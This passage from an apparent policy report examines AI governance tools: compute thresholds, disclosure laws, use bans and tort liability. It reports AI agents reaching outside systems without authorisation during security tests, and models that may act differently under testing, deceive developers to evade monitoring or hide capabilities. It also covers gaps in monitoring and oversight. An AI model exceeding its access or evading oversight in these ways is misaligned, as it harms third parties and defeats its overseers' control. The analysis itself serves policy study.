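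They would make two exemptions. One is for models and data that anyone can download free, since their origins are often impossible to trace. A company could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it, so regulators might still count anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. The exemption would also let a developer start from another developer's powerful open model and count only the additional training. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 addressed this with a separate threshold for further work on models already above the main threshold.

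The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without it, developers would have a reason to do less safety work. But a developer would have to show that the work did not also make the model more capable, which requires a judgement about the model's behaviour. An exemption can therefore make even a simple count depend on a technical judgement. Casper and colleagues propose that developers justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check.

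### Why the line becomes less accurate

Efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold, just as they would loosen a compute cap. DeepSeek-V3 did better on standard benchmarks than the original 2023 GPT-4, although GPT-4 is above the European threshold and V3 is well below it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. In three years it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

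Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which costs less than training the teacher did. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek reported a direct cost of less than $6 million for V3 but left out the cost of R1, which V3 had partly learned from. DeepSeek later reported that training R1 cost $294,000 on top of its base model, so the omission may have been small in this case, but the same accounting could leave out a far more expensive teacher.

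In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. This is still training, so a count of training compute can include it, and California's law explicitly does. But the link between compute and ability came from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The same amount of compute may add much more or much less ability in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

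A training total also leaves out computation during use, such as when a company has a finished model attempt a problem a thousand times and keeps the best answer. Caputo doubts that the European wording, which refers to compute used for training, can cover models that get much of their ability from reasoning at length. He wrote in January 2025, when companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. His argument can hold even if pretraining still works, as long as other methods add abilities that the threshold doesn't reflect.

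Companies may also change their behaviour to stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare the threshold to the American requirement that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. Congress made splitting payments to avoid the reports a crime in itself, and an AI law could similarly address splitting by adding together the compute of related training runs.

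All of this lets more dangerous models stay below the threshold, while cheaper computing lets more developers cross it with ordinary models, so a threshold can become less accurate in both ways as it ages.

### Revising and combining thresholds

The most common reply is that governments should keep updating the numbers. Casper and colleagues suggest doing so every three to six months. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that governments should be able to replace the metric itself if it stops working. In Europe, the Commission can amend the threshold without a new act of the legislature. This power matters because courts can do little about an outdated number. *Rules and Reversibility* explains that the more precisely lawmakers state a rule, the less room judges have to adjust it when conditions change.

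Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the leading edge from models above a certain level of risk. A regulator could track the leading edge using compute figures alone, for example by setting each year's threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the previous year's largest known training run. But that threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, while the compute needed for any given dangerous ability fell, so a growing number of dangerous models would be exempt.

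The regulator would have to lower the compute threshold to keep covering models with the same dangerous ability. If the ability now takes a third of the compute, a threshold of 10²⁶ should fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵; if it takes a tenth, to 10²⁵. The regulator can only tell which figure is right by measuring what smaller models can do, so revising the threshold requires the evaluations it was meant to avoid.

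The regulator does need less from those evaluations than it would for a case-by-case test. It needs an average across many models once or twice a year, so random errors in individual results would partly cancel out. But averaging won't correct errors that affect every model in the same direction, such as those that would arise if models generally behave differently when they recognise a test.

Another reply is to combine compute with other triggers. Toner and Fist collected suggestions that include benchmark scores, the money or energy spent, and the number of users. Some laws also look at the size of the company. Casper and colleagues favour separate thresholds for compute and money, because developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can pay people to write data, which uses no compute, or generate it by machine, which costs less but uses a lot of compute. Officials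 can count money and users without evaluating the model, but benchmark scores require an evaluation.

European law already combines a compute threshold with judgements about capability. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the stricter category, and the Commission can put a model in that category even if it is below the threshold. The earlier example shows how combining a threshold with a test changes the errors, assuming that the errors of the two are independent.

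| A run is blocked if | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| It is above the line | 1 | 31 |
| It fails the test | 4 | 9 |
| It is above the line and fails the test | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| It is above the line or fails the test | 0.4 | 36.9 |

With these figures, the weak test alone is never the best of the four options. Blocking a run only when it meets both conditions is best if a missed danger is less than about 7.8 times as bad as a blocked safe run, and blocking when it meets either one is best above about 9.8 times. The line alone is best in the narrow range between. So even a poor test can be a useful supplement to a line. The advantage would shrink if the mistakes were not independent, and they may not be, since a developer determined to stay under the line would probably also try to pass the test.

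Regulators could proceed more gradually, starting with general principles and turning them into precise rules as knowledge grows. Toner and Fist propose that developers first report the assessments they already run, and that regulators later make the best ones compulsory. The gradual approach worked poorly in bank licensing. The office that chartered banks made decisions under the same law for more than a century but rarely explained them, so hardly any precedents developed. AI regulators could repeat the mistake if the reasons for their decisions rest on confidential evidence, as did much of METR's assessment of Anthropic. General principles will become useful rules only if regulators publish enough of their reasoning for others to apply and criticise it.

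On the five-stage test, a compute threshold resembles the compute cap examined earlier. Trigger, detection and judgement depend on counting compute, unless a developer claims an exemption for safety work, but at the release stage someone has to assess risk to decide where to move the threshold. The duty stage may also require assessing risk, because the threshold determines who has duties but not what they are. The EU's duty to evaluate models, for example, has a technical dependency even though its trigger does not. Toner and Fist thought in 2023 that it was too early to prescribe particular assessments, but that governments could already require developers to register their largest models and report how they trained and tested them.

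## Can governments demand information before they have safety standards?

Governments can make AI companies disclose what they are building, which tests they have run and what has gone wrong, even when nobody agrees on what counts as safe. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that do this. Such laws work better when they require plain facts, such as how many chips a company uses, than when they require a company to state whether its model is dangerous, because the company may not know and officials may not notice if its answer is wrong.

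### Why ask before deciding what is safe

Regulators usually base standards on what companies already do. The Environmental Protection Agency could make factories match the cleanest 12 per cent of their industry only because it could find out what each factory emitted. To make every frontier developer match the safeguards of the most careful ones, a regulator would have to know what those safeguards are and how often they fail.

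Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't publish enough to show whether they are keeping AI under control, and that their claims about it are too imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks talk of "auditing" safety is premature. Companies and outside investigators should first produce far more evidence, and publish it in enough detail for rival companies to copy what works and for other scientists to draw their own conclusions. Cotra is writing mainly about voluntary publication, but a government could require it.

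### Ways to get information

Through registration, a regulator learns which companies are in the industry. Each company files its name and owners, and perhaps a list of its largest models or data centres. Periodic reports keep the regulator up to date and can reveal trends, while incident reports cover a particular event and must be filed by a deadline. Companies provide all of this information on forms, so the regulator learns only what the forms cover.

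A power to demand documents lets officials follow up on a strange answer and see original records, such as test logs, instead of a summary. Inspection goes further by letting them visit a data centre or question the model themselves. Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing employees who report problems, which makes lying to officials riskier because some employee usually knows the truth. Lawsuits can also force out documents, but mostly after harm has happened.

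### What the laws require

The first American reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to report their plans for very large training runs, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect the reports every quarter, but it never finished the rule. Congress had not voted on the duty, so President Trump could end it by revoking the order.

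The European Commission has stronger powers. A company must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the compute threshold. The Commission can demand documents, and if these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse or supply misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

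Three U.S. states have acted in place of Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework. All three require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report "critical safety incidents".

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
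|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
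| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The original version of New York's law was stricter. It allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It also defined large developers by their compute, which the legislature replaced with revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is easy to check, but a well-funded laboratory could train a very large model before it sells anything, and so avoid the fullest duties.

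New York has already opened registration for large developers, The Paypers reported in November 2026. In Illinois, the state disclosure requirement and whistleblower protections take effect a year before the framework and audit requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That order makes sense because a company can identify itself and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers without any safety science.

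### Which questions need a model evaluation

Governments can demand factual information before they have safety standards. An inspector can check the number of chips a company claims to own against its purchase orders and electricity bills. A company can report that someone broke in and copied a model, regardless of how dangerous the model is. It can also report which tests it ran and the scores. The tests may be poor, but a regulator can keep the scores and reinterpret them when researchers understand the tests better.

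The question "Does this model pose a catastrophic risk?" is much harder to answer, and the state laws rely on it heavily. California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. If a company's tests can't detect the danger, the company will report in good faith that the risk is low.

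The same problem affects incident reports. California treats the theft of a model as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company whose best model is stolen by a foreign spy may not have to report it. New York's definition, set out in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, includes a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company judges this first, and if it decides the risk hasn't materially increased, the state may never learn of the event.

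Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a report on every theft or deception and letting the regulator interpret it. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer, since its signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model, within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set the search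 had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

Nobody appears to have been injured, so the four incidents probably fall outside California's definition, but Anthropic disclosed them anyway. Even if the definition had covered them, a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would not have required a report on the January incident until August. An outsider's need for records was more effective in this case than a deadline would have been.

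Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts, so a duty to report incidents depends partly on working automated monitoring, even when the incident itself is a plain fact.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

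The most detailed evidence on what outsiders can learn from a company's records comes from an October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues at METR. They used the confidential version of Anthropic's risk report to review the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training.

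The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out that the models were misaligned, and they weren't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic lists similar limitations in the report, including that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes. The confidential version did change the reviewers' minds on one point, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have learned the same thing without a standard for monitoring.

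METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August 12 and October 29, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic shared test results for unreleased models and data from its training runs, and let its researchers explain the figures. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

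Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Their main benchmark analysis gave a ratio of 1.9. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these fitted the data about equally well. The evaluators confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

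If this was the best evidence available, no regulator could reliably apply a law that took effect when research had doubled in speed. But some of the most useful evidence was simple, such as the date most Anthropic employees could start using each unreleased model. These dates let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as the ones the public had seen. A government could require every frontier developer to report them, and would then know how far each company's internal models were ahead of the ones it sold.

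Anthropic's public and private wording also differed. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Its confidential estimate was only slightly under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a court would struggle to penalise a company for a statement like Anthropic's, which was accurate as far as anyone knew.

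### Who reads the answers

A regulator also needs staff who can recognise a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The reviewers also objected to the small sample, and knew from METR's own research that people answering such surveys often misjudge how much AI helps them.

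If they had seen only the company's evidence, they would probably have disagreed with its conclusion. They accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. An official without those tests, or without experience with such surveys, might have approved the report for bad reasons or rejected it even though its conclusion was right.

California and New York have given this work to agencies with other specialities. California's Office of Emergency Services deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. New York is setting up an office within the department that, according to Davis Polk, is responsible for administering the law and enforcing parts of it. Both agencies can hire specialists, but they will compete for them with companies that pay far more. The European Commission can appoint outside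 experts, which partly solves this problem as long as enough experts are independent of the companies.

### Cost, secrets and paperwork

Particle News reported that trade groups opposed the Illinois bill partly because it could affect liability and open-source work. The direct cost seems modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, especially since one set of documents can satisfy most of the requirements in all three states. New York can also accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own incident reports. However, the people best able to write a risk report are often safety researchers, who would otherwise be making the models safer. This is a good reason to require existing records wherever possible and to keep newly written assessments short.

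Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's October assessment were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anyone worried about the speed of AI development has reason to take that concern seriously, even though the redactions also benefit Anthropic commercially. A government can read such material without publishing it, as drug regulators and bank supervisors routinely do. California lets companies redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

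But secrecy weakens the argument that information will lead to standards. If only the regulator sees the evidence, rival companies can't copy good safeguards and outside scientists can't correct the regulator's mistakes. Cotra points out that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly through publications, because legal and social barriers make private sharing difficult. A regulator could limit this problem by publishing how often safeguards failed, and why, without revealing details of how a company trains its models.

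Critics also suspect that reporting laws will produce little but paperwork. In Illinois, for example, an independent auditor must check every year whether a company has followed its own safety framework, a requirement that Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes has no equivalent in California or New York. If a company promises to run a certain test before release, the auditor can confirm that it did so without knowing whether the test is any good, so a company that promises less is more likely to pass. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policies, complained that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its voluntary policy and had no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

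The American fines are also small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002 per cent of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. Such a company might reasonably prefer paying the American fine to making an embarrassing disclosure.

Even so, companies sometimes disclose things that make them look bad. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists disclosures from the August report, including training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either. Disclosure can also change a company's behaviour without any limit on what it does. In 1986 Congress required American factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, and reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, though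 other laws and new estimation methods account for some of that fall. Neighbours and newspapers could also compare factories by tonnes released, whereas AI companies' reports don't yet contain a comparably meaningful figure.

Gyges (2026) makes a related complaint about voluntary oversight in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Amodei had compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. This addresses none of Gyges's three points, because Anthropic can still withdraw the access. The objection is a good argument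 for giving inspectors legal powers, as Congress did for steamboats in 1852.

A well-drafted reporting law can do without model evaluations at most stages of the five-stage test. The trigger is a company's compute and revenue, which officials can measure. The duty does not depend on technical tools when it covers chips, dates, thefts and test records, but it does when the company must assess catastrophic risk. Detection relies on auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers, and on monitoring good enough for the company to notice its own incidents. At the judgement stage, a court can easily decide that a report was late or missing, but it would need expert help to decide that a risk assessment was misleading. Release is the easiest stage, because a reporting duty does not stop anyone from building or selling a model and so can stay in force indefinitely without anyone having to prove that models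 have become safe. But this also means that a government that learns of a dangerous model from a report needs another power to stop it.

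## Can uses of AI be banned without testing models?

A government can ban a harmful use of AI regardless of which model is used. If an employer uses AI to read workers' moods through a webcam, a court only has to establish what the employer did. Such bans work without model evaluations when they target the person who commits a visible act. They are weaker when the users are hidden or very numerous. Lawmakers can then make developers prevent the act, but this requires safeguards that work.

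### The European bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists the uses of AI that European lawmakers consider unacceptable. García Majado (2025) explains in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that nobody could use these practices without putting fundamental rights at risk. Lawmakers made that judgement when they wrote the list. The original eight bans have applied since February 2025.

| Banned use | What the ban turns on |
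|---|---|
| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images | The practice |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | The practice |
| Inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | The practice |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality | The practice |
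| Live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions | The practice |
| Manipulating or deceiving people into harmful decisions | The effect: significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The effect: significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | The effect: unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |

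The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind courts, give the details. A call centre may not analyse its workers' voices to infer that they are angry, but the workplace ban doesn't stop it from doing this to customers. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, and software that guesses a mood from written text is outside the ban because it uses no biometric data. Lawyers can argue about these distinctions without knowing how accurate the software is. Lawmakers banned the practice partly because they doubted that software could read emotions reliably.

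### A ban on a practice: scraping faces

The scraping ban prohibits using AI to build or expand a face recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It also prohibits selling a system for that purpose.

Detection is harder. The American company Clearview AI had collected about three billion photographs before the *New York Times* made it widely known in January 2020. Once an agency finds such a database, it can decide the case from the stored images, the collection software and the company's contracts. It may have to argue about what "untargeted" means, since the Commission's guidelines allow searches for a particular person, but it doesn't need to measure how well the system recognises faces.

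The ban has no expiry date, and a company can't avoid it by proving that its product is accurate. The Commission reviews the list of banned uses every year, and lawmakers could shorten it for any reason.

Fining a company doesn't guarantee that it will pay. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million under an older privacy law. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. Better model tests would not have helped the authority collect the money.

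### A ban on an effect: manipulation

The manipulation ban requires much more evidence. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the ban's wording, which covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". An agency must also show that the technique seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, or was meant to. It must show too that they made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

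Suppose a lender's chatbot pushes customers to borrow. Of 10,000 customers who use it, 300 take out loans they can't repay. Among 10,000 similar customers who apply on an ordinary form, 200 do. The chatbot probably caused about 100 of the 300 bad loans, but nobody can tell which ones. The ban also covers harm to a "group of persons", so an agency could probably rely on the comparison between the two groups, but it would first have to obtain it. Internet companies often run such experiments on their own customers, so a power to demand documents would help a great deal. Internal messages could also show that the lender meant to mislead people, but they would not prove that anyone was harmed.

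On the five-stage test, the trigger and the judgement both depend on what the system does to people. If the harm has already happened, records and witnesses may be enough. To act earlier, an agency has to predict how customers will respond, which usually requires a model evaluation. The duty and detection stages have a similar problem, because a company may not know that its chatbot is manipulating customers, and the customers may not notice either. The ban never expires, but a lender that wants to bring back a modified chatbot needs evidence that the new version behaves differently.

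National authorities have been able to impose fines for breaches of Article 5 since August 2025, but none appears to have announced a fine by early December 2026. Slow administration is at least part of the reason. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lawmakers acknowledged delays in setting up national supervision. Some companies may also have quietly dropped banned products, in which case the ban succeeded without leaving an enforcement record.

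### When a ban needs safeguards

The same regulation added two bans to Article 5. One covers realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The bans followed worldwide outrage over nude images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced of people without their consent, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. Both apply from 2 December 2026 (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but small companies face the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

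The bans prohibit people from using any AI system for the purpose of making such material. Companies may not sell a system intended for it, and no testing is needed to apply this rule to an app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs. But the bans also cover a general image generator if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This part depends on technical tools because, according to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

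Testing whether an image generator will produce illegal images is easier than testing a model for catastrophic risk, because an inspector can make a request and look at the result. If 1,000 varied requests all fail, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar requests would succeed. But a service that received 100,000 such requests a day could still produce up to 300 illegal images, and determined users may find wordings that the inspector never tried. Tests for child sexual abuse material are also legally difficult, since producing it can be a crime even for a tester. The amendments allow for legitimate testing, but only where national law provides a defence.

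Lawmakers had good reason to accept this dependency, because policing users one at a time is very hard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds a day. If only the users are responsible, the police have to pursue each case, while the developer may have no duty to prevent the next one. At one case per investigator per week, this would take 70,000 investigators. A safeguard that stopped 99 per cent of the frauds would leave 100 a day, but someone would have to check that it was that effective.

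### American bans

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Companies may not offer therapy to the public through AI, and licensed therapists may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or detect their emotions. Therapists may still use it for administrative work such as scheduling. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation without showing that the AI gave bad advice.

This makes the law easy to apply, but it would also ban an AI therapist that was better than a human therapist, or better than the long wait many patients face. The law probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that nobody markets as therapy, even if many people use it that way. Illinois can enforce the ban without evaluating models, but deciding whether to keep it will eventually require evidence about how well AI therapy works.

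A use-based law can also become very broad. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other important services. Because the bill counted small steps towards a decision as decisions, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement.

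Texas dropped that bill in 2025 and passed a narrower law, which took effect in January 2026. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. A prosecutor can prove intent from emails and product plans without testing the model, but this ban doesn't cover a developer that causes the same harm through carelessness.

### Autonomous weapons

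The AI Act does not cover military systems. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately, under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons that 128 countries have joined. In November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, after some countries objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and every decision required consensus. The conference therefore gave no mandate for a binding treaty, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). No ban exists yet, and the new instrument may be voluntary.

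In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a group of government experts provisionally defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The definition doesn't mention how capable the software is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to prohibit such weapons if they are designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A court could apply the prohibition by asking what the weapon was for. The committee has also long called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and applying that ban would require technical tests.

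The same treaty already contains a ban based on purpose. In 1995 its members prohibited laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban, partly because armies already find them useful. They are also harder to detect. A drone that a soldier steers may look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and a software update can turn one into the other. Inspectors might need access to the code or mission records, which armies rarely share with rivals.

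### What use bans can and cannot reach

Supporters of use-based rules argue that such rules leave developers free to experiment. The European ban on sexual deepfakes, for example, explicitly allows companies to develop the technical ability to produce such images, and restricts only what they sell and how people use it. Courts also have centuries of experience judging acts such as fraud and blackmail, and can apply it whether or not the culprit used AI. Ball, who thinks use-based rules are insufficient, still expects after-the-fact enforcement to remain the main way to police illegal uses.

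Private use is one gap, because someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer leaves few traces for an inspector to find. The AI Act doesn't impose its duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026), so ordinary criminal law has to deal with them. But criminal law may do little to deter the worst users. Mass murder is already illegal, and a person willing to release a deadly virus is unlikely to worry about an additional offence of using AI to design it.

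General-purpose models also make bans harder to write, because legislators can only ban the uses they think of. The original Article 5 did not specifically ban AI that makes sexual images of real people, although such software already existed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect future models to open up entirely new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity. Bans on specific uses will therefore often come late, and a broad category meant to cover every future use may also cover job advertisements.

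The most serious gap in use bans for frontier AI is that harm can arise before anyone puts a model to a forbidden use. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model may learn to deceive people during training, and that its users, who may even be the victims, will usually be unable to detect this. They propose regulating the companies that build the models. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A company could also legally rely on a misaligned model for its own research. OpenAI agents were taking part in a security evaluation when they broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

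A ban on an observable practice needs no model evaluation at any of the five stages, though inspectors may struggle to find breaches. A ban on a harmful effect usually needs evidence of the system's behaviour at the trigger and judgement stages, and again when a company wants to return with a modified product. If the law makes developers prevent misuse, the duty also depends on working safeguards. Permanent bans avoid having to prove a model safe before the rule can end, but lawmakers deciding whether a ban still makes sense will need evidence about the harm it prevents and the benefits it blocks.

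## Can lawsuits deter AI catastrophe without agreed safety standards?

A company can owe money for harm even if it broke no specific rule about AI. Courts can therefore hear cases before regulators agree on safety standards, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. However, without a safety standard to refer to, a court usually has to decide for itself what precautions the company should have taken. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide this, because the company is liable whether or not it was careless. But no company could pay for a true catastrophe, and the best-known proposal for dealing with this depends on a risk estimate that nobody can yet make well.

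### What a victim has to prove

Tort law lets people sue over injuries that others cause them, and its most general claim is negligence. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a developer's test and deletes the surgery schedule. A patient misses an operation and becomes seriously ill. To win a negligence case against the developer, the patient has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the developer owed the patient reasonable care. Courts usually accept this if physical injury was foreseeable, but they are more reluctant if someone has only lost money.
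2. Breach: the developer left out a reasonable precaution.
3. Causation: the patient would not have become ill anyway, and the illness was a foreseeable enough result of the breach.
4. Damage: the patient suffered a loss that the law compensates, such as medical costs.

Breach is where the missing standard matters. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described it as a comparison of costs. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

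B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss. Economists usually take P to be how much the precaution would have reduced the chance of that loss. Suppose that monitoring the agents would have cost $2 million and that the accident cost $500 million. If monitoring reduces the chance of such an accident by one percentage point, it is worth $5 million, and leaving it out is negligent. If it reduces the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth only $500,000, and leaving it out is reasonable. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they can't judge negligence without some idea of how well the monitoring works, which is a technical question.

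Judges often consider what other companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, but common practice doesn't settle the question. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible for not providing working radios, even though few tugs had them. He reasoned that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because American courts ask what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common. A plaintiff could cite industry guidance that tells developers to keep dangerous tests off the internet. This works well for precautions that engineers understand, but it doesn't help a jury decide how much refusal training is enough.

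Negligence cases also give companies a reason not to investigate their own models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, point out that the companies that warn most honestly about risks create the most evidence that they foresaw them, and expect company lawyers to push for less candour. A company could reply that its warnings show it took the danger seriously, but its lawyers may not want to rely on that. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, and finds this especially worrying because society depends on developers to discover the risks. He still defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for AI lawsuits because it is so flexible.

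### What strict liability removes

Some activities remain dangerous however careful people are. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will injure outsiders. A developer might take every reasonable precaution and owe nothing, and the victims would bear the loss.

Under strict liability, the developer has to pay even if the hospital patient can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. He explains that the law treats such activities as "abnormally dangerous", meaning that they are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when people do them carefully. A court would have to decide whether training a frontier model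 belongs in this category, which is a judgement about risk. A legislature could make that judgement once by listing the activity in a law.

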